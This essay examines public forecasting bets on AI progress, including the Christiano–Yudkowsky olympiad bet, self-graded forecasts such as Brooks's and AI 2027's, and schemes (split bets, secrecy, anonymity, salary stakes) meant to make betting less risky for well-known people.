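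In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than 4% that it could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold more than 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, a reader who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, since 16% is twice 8%. If it didn't, the reader would give Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, since 92% is about 1.1 times 84%.

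A commenter thought that doubling anyone's weight was far too much, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to "just not update much", and moved the rule to a footnote. He was also uneasy about his position because he suspected that most people in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability above 16%, so Yudkowsky would get credit for a view that wasn't especially daring.

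*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* describes how models from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025. OpenAI's model had the same two exam sessions of four and a half hours as the students, without tools or internet access. Yudkowsky won by the rule he and Christiano had written down. But the models failed the hardest problem, as Christiano had more confidently expected. He had said in advance that a gold medal without solving that problem would change his mind less.

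Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question was about 0.71 and Christiano's about 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. A commenter under Christiano's post reported betting an early Manifold market on the question down from 58% to 40%, and thought this was a very good bet. The traders in that market, who were mostly unknown and used play money, were closer than either of the famous forecasters.

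Even a question this simple needed someone to clarify its terms. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued at length about whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano eventually joined in and said it couldn't, because the AI had to exist before the contest.

According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, people who had been paying attention learned little about AI from the medals, because other results in the previous year had already shown models working at about that level. The forecasts still have some value as a test of the forecasters, who made them more than three years earlier, but most of the evidence about who was right came in gradually, before anyone could settle the question.

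### Forecasters who grade themselves

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up pretty well after eight years and that he had been a little too optimistic.

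Brooks mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is right if it happens later or never. These predictions resemble Caplan's bets that nothing dramatic will happen. A few of Brooks's predictions are riskier. For example, he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area no earlier than 2027 but by 2031, and he now sees a serious risk that the second part will be wrong. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

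In mid-2026, Brooks judged seven of his forecasts before their dates had arrived (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He conceded that he had been too optimistic in expecting suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026. He marked the other six correct, including one that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He had meant cars with no human help, but he also counted services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can step in, which made the forecast more likely to fail. He still declared it safe because Waymo expected to reach ten cities in 2026 and would need to be in five times as many a year later.

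Elsewhere he grades himself more leniently. He uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but that he thinks aren't what people originally promised. His main example is Waymo's reliance on remote staff. He has a point, but someone who had bet against him would want a neutral judge. His newer predictions, for the decade to 2036, are also vaguer. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared to human hands.

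The AI Futures Project has been grading a much more dramatic forecast, its own *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the progress they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

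Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want those to dominate. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider the previous autumn, was more generous and put reality only about a month behind the forecast.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some of the older predictions, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable. The dropped predictions included the SWE-bench miss, but also some about computing power that had mostly held up. They admitted that their worst error was about how much AI would matter to the public, as measured by one survey, and that China had apparently not merged its AI projects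 as it did in the scenario.

By November the problem was the opposite. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Even the most aggressive model they had published in August gave this less than a 4% chance. That one result would have favored the forecast of a rival who had said 25% over theirs by more than 6 to 1.

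This is a better test than grading the scenario, which describes one course of events without giving its probability. Members of the team have now estimated the probability of something bigger, putting the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. But these estimates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and in the same post the team urges companies to slow it. If there is a pause, nobody will be able to show that the estimates were wrong.

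People who grade their own forecasts can be lenient, and a commenter on Manifold's questions about Marcus objects to self-grading in general after seeing some questionable verdicts. But some self-graders give themselves poor marks. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Publishing a forecast's original wording matters more than who grades it, because anyone who disagrees with the grade can then regrade it.

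### Does scoring reach the most famous people?

Outsiders also score predictions, but mostly those of people who have written down many specific claims. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 22 predictions each by Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 by Ajeya Cotra. All three are well known among people who follow AI forecasting, and none runs an AI company. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of the essay's main claims as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

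Surveys produce better data because everybody answers the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast, at the end of 2024, where benchmarks, risks, revenue and public opinion would be a year later. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much as they did. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence took part, published their answers and found that they had made the same two errors. But a survey tests only the people who fill it in, and famous people can skip one even more quietly than they can ignore a bet.

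The most famous people therefore get graded mainly when they name a date, as Musk and Hinton did in the forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger marked wrong. Nobody can mark Hinton's 10% estimate wrong. Marcus and Brundage needed ten tasks to make their disagreement about AGI something a panel could judge, and an interviewer is unlikely to ask for that much detail.

There is little sign that poor forecasting results have hurt anyone's reputation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, after his team had twice reported that events were behind the scenario. Christiano lost the olympiad forecast, and by September 2026 he had also abandoned his reassuring view and was warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. Semafor treated his warning as news and counted him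 among the field's top pioneers. In November, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of how people were revising their forecasts, named Christiano's new predictions as one of the two most prominent reactions to METR's report.

Mowshowitz, who thought many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, wrote that "Past predictive failures are not what is important." That attitude is sensible for someone trying to work out what happens next, but it also means forecasters suffer little for having been wrong. Brooks may even have gained from keeping score of his predictions. In January, Hiltzik (2026) told Los Angeles Times readers in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* that they should be thankful for him.

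Nobody measured how much audiences trusted these people before and after they were graded. All of them volunteered for the scrutiny, which may have made audiences more forgiving. A case in which someone is graded against their will would be more revealing. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI can be checked in early 2027, and Redwood Research has already written down what would count as the forecast coming true.

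## What would make a public bet less risky for a well-known person?

The best remedy depends on why a person is reluctant to bet. They may fear losing so much standing that editors stop treating them as an authority, or privately doubt a claim their followers think is certain. They may expect people to remember a loss and forget a win, or not want to give a challenger publicity. No change to the way people bet addresses all these concerns, and most changes hide something that observers would like to know.

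### Many small bets instead of one

Someone who makes ten independent bets, each with a 70% chance of winning, has a 97% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97). They should expect about three losses, so one loss is hardly evidence against them.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did the reverse when they combined ten tasks into one bet. If AI can do seven of the tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage loses the whole bet, whereas separate bets on each task would have given him seven wins and three losses.

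Making more bets also protects a skilled person from bad luck. The table shows the chance that the person with a reputation of 0.9 ends up below the 0.85 needed to count as an authority, again assuming that skilled forecasters win 70% of such bets and unskilled ones 40%.

| Number of bets | Wins needed to stay above the line | If skilled | If unskilled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 60% | 33% |
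| 10 | 6 | 15% | 83% | 22% |
| 30 | 17 | 4% | 95% | 13% |

Splitting a bet helps people who are as good as their audience thinks and exposes those who aren't. After ten bets, a typical skilled forecaster has seven wins and a reputation of 0.98, while a typical unskilled one has four wins and a reputation of 0.57. A person who privately doubts their own ability should therefore prefer a single bet, because they can blame one loss on luck. Someone who dislikes any uncertainty about their reputation should also prefer a single bet, because ten results can move it much further than one.

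Small bets don't help if people remember only losses, because the 97% figure means critics will almost certainly have a loss to quote. A bettor can answer them only with a complete public list of their bets, like Caplan's.

The bets must also be independent, which is rare with AI. If all ten depend on how fast AI improves, one wrong estimate of that pace could lose them all, and critics could report ten losses.

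People who choose their own bets can also build a good record by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove a version of this for Brier scores. A forecaster whose average score is 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Sempere and Lawsen suggest making everyone answer every question, or scoring skipped questions as if the forecaster had given the crowd's median answer. For a well-known bettor, this would mean letting someone else choose the ten questions.

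### Keeping a bet secret until it is over

Two people could agree on a bet, deposit the terms with a third party and publish them only after the result. The challenger would get no publicity in the meantime, and nobody could taunt whoever was behind. Caplan would have avoided a Guardian article in 2023 about a bet that runs until 2029.

Secrecy doesn't protect anyone who is afraid of falling below a threshold, because the loss eventually comes out. It would protect them if they could choose whether to reveal the loss, but the record would then be nearly worthless. Suppose an unskilled forecaster with a reputation of 0.9 makes ten secret bets, wins four and mentions only those. An audience that suspected nothing would raise the forecaster's reputation to 0.99, although the full record should lower it to 0.57. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can already do something like this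 by entering several competitions and publicising their best results. The third party would therefore have to publish every bet, including the losses.

Even then, observers wouldn't see the odds while they were still useful. If Moll and MacAskill had kept their bet secret, nobody else would know until about 2034 that two well-informed people were willing to bet on explosive growth at 4 to 1. A secret offer is also easier to refuse, since the public never hears about the refusal.

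Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he and other chief executives had a betting pool in a group chat on the first year in which a one-person company would be worth a billion dollars. This suggests that being famous doesn't stop people from betting privately among friends, though Altman didn't say how much money was involved, if any.

Outsiders can't learn much from the pool because they don't know who chose which year or what exactly counts. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026) said the prediction had come true with Medvi, a company that sells weight-loss drugs online and was on course for $1.8 billion in sales that year. Its founder had used AI for most of the work but had also hired his brother. The post counted Medvi anyway because the two were closely related. If Altman had made a public bet with written terms,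 he would probably have lost it because of the second employee.

### Betting without a name

Anonymity gives the most protection. An anonymous bettor can't lose standing or make a challenger famous, and has no reason to bet for show. But observers can no longer judge a named person, which was the point of asking famous people to bet. A permanent pseudonym would preserve the track record, but the well-known person could still say something different under their own name.

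Sempere and Lawsen suggest hiding the names of winners. They worry less about forecasters who fear looking bad than about those who are too eager to look brilliant. If only the top few places bring prestige, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, because an extreme forecast that comes true stands out. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true odds and competed against 30 others. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly, and 17.3% of the time by misstating how uncertain they were on two of the questions. Hiding the winners' names would remove the prestige and therefore the temptation to exaggerate, but organisers might then have to pay larger prizes.

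Anonymous betting on AI already exists, but it has raised suspicions of insider trading, a problem that named bets mostly avoid. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on the prediction market Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The bets added to those suspicions. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, Gizmodo reported, citing Wired.

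Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found that few of the more than 100 firms it contacted had explicit rules on the subject. OpenAI was one that did, and it bans bets that use confidential information. A senior person at an AI company would find it hard to bet on AI without using such information, and if they bet anonymously, the people betting against them couldn't know to suspect it.

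### Anonymous conflicts, named forecasts

Experts can also stay anonymous in a narrower way. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, model a panel of named experts who must all file sealed yes-or-no reports on the same question. Each expert leans towards one answer, perhaps because of a tie to an industry, and finds it costly to report against that leaning. When the truth comes out, the public revises its opinion of each expert's ability. An auditor knows which way everyone leans and commits in advance to one of three rules, which takes effect once the reports are in:

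- publish nothing about the experts' leanings
- publish each expert's leaning by name
- publish only how many experts lean each way

If experts behave the same way under each rule, the count is as useful as the full list of names for working out the right answer. But the rules differ in how much an expert's reputation gains from following evidence that goes against their leaning. In a large panel where almost everyone else follows their evidence, this gain is smallest when names are published, four times as large under secrecy, and five times as large when only the count is published.

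Naming the experts who have industry ties is the weakest option because it gives them an excuse. If the public knows that an expert has a tie, it blames the tie for a wrong report in the industry's favour and hardly lowers its opinion of the expert's ability. Experts don't have that excuse if their ties are secret. If the public is told only how many experts lean each way, it can also compare that count with the reports. When the two don't match, at least one expert must have reported against their leaning, and the public has to reconsider which expert did so.

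The count does better than secrecy only in panels of ten or more. On the same scale, it scores 1 for a single expert, about 2.3 for a panel of three and 4.8 for a panel of 50. Even in large panels it doesn't guarantee candour, because everyone could still follow their leaning.

This model offers little help with bets. Its experts can't refuse to answer, and a remedy mainly has to address refusal. Their forecasts stay public under their own names, and the count makes accuracy matter more to their reputations, which a well-known person nervous about betting is unlikely to want. A bet also has only two sides, far fewer than ten. Lukyanov and Salakhov acknowledge that a count hides nothing if people can already guess which way each person leans, as they usually can with the head of an AI company or a campaigner for a pause.

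The rule would suit a large compulsory survey better. A government could require its AI advisers to file sealed forecasts, then publish them with the number of advisers who own shares in AI companies. A company founder may also have less to lose from a bet on rapid progress than an independent academic does, because listeners can blame a wrong prediction on salesmanship instead of bad judgement.

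### Staking part of a pundit's salary

In 2012 Nate Silver, whose election forecasts appeared in the New York Times, offered a critic a bet on the presidential election. The paper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, called this inappropriate for a Times journalist and said it would help critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that the Times should require its pundits to bet. He proposed that the Times stake part of Silver's salary at the odds Silver's model implied, choose his side at random, and tell him about the bet only after the election.

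The random side matters because it gives Silver no reason to want either candidate to win. Suppose he gives Barack Obama a 75% chance against Mitt Romney, and the two sides of the bet put up $1,000 between them. The Obama side puts up $750 and the Romney side $250, so Silver's possible results are:

| | Silver has the Obama side | Silver has the Romney side |
|---|---|---|
| Obama wins | gains $250 | loses $250 |
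| Romney wins | loses $750 | gains $750 |

Each row averages zero, so Silver can't expect to profit from either result. If he always had the Obama side, he would want Obama to win and would be tempted to publish a probability below his real estimate, because that would make his side of the bet cheaper.

The arrangement also gives Silver a reason to be accurate, but a weak one, though Tabarrok thought it would make him very interested in accuracy. His average gain is zero whatever probability he publishes, so exaggerating only makes the bet riskier. If he believes Obama has a 75% chance of winning but publishes 95%, his pay changes by just $50 if Obama wins and by $950 if Romney wins. The average squared gain or loss is proportional to his expected Brier score, so a person who dislikes risk does best by being honest. But the difference is small. The typical swing (the standard deviation) is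 about $433 if he is honest and $477 if he exaggerates.

The details of the bet could make exaggeration profitable. If the Times always staked $1,000 of Silver's salary, instead of fixing the combined stakes at $1,000, he could publish 90% while believing 75% and expect to make about $667. Half the time he would get the Romney side at 9 to 1, when he believed the fair odds were 3 to 1. A bonus that shrinks as his Brier score rises would be simpler and would reward honesty directly.

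The scheme protects a reputation better than it first appears to. There is no challenger to publicise the bet, and losing the money isn't embarrassing, since a coin toss decided Silver's side. His published forecast could still embarrass him, so the scheme doesn't help someone who is afraid of falling below a threshold. A pundit with private doubts would have to publish a less confident number or stop giving numbers. Observers would also learn less than they would from a voluntary bet, because they couldn't tell whether the pundit would have chosen to accept it.

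No employer seems to have tried this, and several news organisations have instead restricted betting by their staff. ProPublica's *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that its staff may not use prediction markets to bet on news events, even events they don't cover. NPR and the New York Times have issued similar rules. ProPublica still allows small office pools on the Oscars and most bets on sport, but it worries that readers will doubt a reporter's fairness if an employee has money on the outcome. A blind bet on a random side would remove the actual bias, but readers might still be suspicious unless they understood how the bet worked, and ProPublica wants to avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

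The scheme also needs an employer, but many of the best-known AI forecasters run their own companies or write for themselves. Only social pressure could penalize them for refusing to bet. Tabarrok argued on Marginal Revolution that such pressure catches people who talk nonsense and, like a tax, should also reduce the amount of nonsense, because people who may have to bet think more carefully before they speak.

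Dourado mostly agrees but wonders whether having fewer wild claims would be entirely good. They waste people's time, but if there are enough of them, a few turn out to be true. He also notes that he was frequently bombarded with belligerent or odd challenges, and that Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers. If every refusal damaged a person's reputation, the most famous people would suffer most, however good their judgement. It might be fairer to expect one or two serious bets a year, against opponents the person chooses.

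### Prestige for winners

Another approach is to make winning more valuable. The political writer Richard Hanania once expected prediction markets to transform the search for truth, but by 2026 he had concluded that money alone wouldn't make that happen. Trading in these markets is zero-sum, so people with savings do better in shares, and the best forecasters probably work at hedge funds. Few people trade on the deep questions that pundits argue about. Asterisk likewise found that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up more than 80% of trading on Polymarket.

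Hanania wants forecasting to bring prestige as well as money. He imagines Polymarket funding a forecasting centre at a major university, run by someone like Hanson or Tetlock, to test how well different ideologies predict events. It would resemble Metaculus with real money and would probably need a large subsidy. One of his readers replied that anyone really good at forecasting could already make millions on prediction markets. The reader suspected that pundits don't try because forecasting is hard and has little to do with being popular.

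Prediction markets have gained some prestige since Hanania's enthusiasm faded, but individual forecasters have not. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Polymarket, Kalshi and similar companies have made deals since November 2025 to supply betting data to CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones and others. A viewer who sees a market's probability on television doesn't learn which traders were right.

Someone afraid of losing their status as an authority would bet only if they valued the prestige of winning very highly. In the example with one bet, they are twice as likely to win as to lose, so if the money is negligible, that prestige must be worth about half as much to them as their status. People without that status would bet for much less, so a forecasting centre would probably attract lesser-known people first. Famous people might follow if editors began choosing experts from its rankings, because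 people would then notice their absence.

Sempere and Lawsen's simulation suggests that if the centre made its top three forecasters famous, it would encourage extreme predictions. When the prize is money, organisers can avoid this by holding a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, but they can't sensibly award prestige that way. They could instead rank people over many questions. In the simulation, misstating one answer helped much less once a tournament had about ten questions. Such a ranking would take years to produce if the questions were about the 2030s.

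### Credit for losing well

Audiences could also go easier on people who lose and promptly admit it, as readers did with Barnett. Caplan's pledge is a similar commitment for winners, but spectators haven't made it.

If losers gained as much respect as winners, a bet would be a weak test of judgement, because people with poor judgement could bet as freely as everyone else. But a small amount of credit for the loser might be enough. The person with a reputation of 0.9 falls to 0.82 after a loss and needs only another 0.03 to remain an authority. That credit would narrow the gap between winning and losing from 0.12 to 0.09, so the test would lose about a quarter of its force.

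A public bet may be less risky if audiences judge honesty and skill separately. Someone who loses, pays and explains the mistake has shown that they are honest, so an editor could reasonably trust them more as a source while trusting their next forecast a little less. This would help most where editors care about honesty as well as accuracy, and wouldn't help someone whose audience wants only correct predictions.

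Bettors could deal with uneven memory without hiding anything. Karnofsky and Caplan's terms require the loser to concede in public. Other bettors could go further and agree to both publish the same short statement, giving the original odds, the result and each person's full record of bets. Both sides would then have to disclose, for example, that the winner had been a 4 to 1 favourite.
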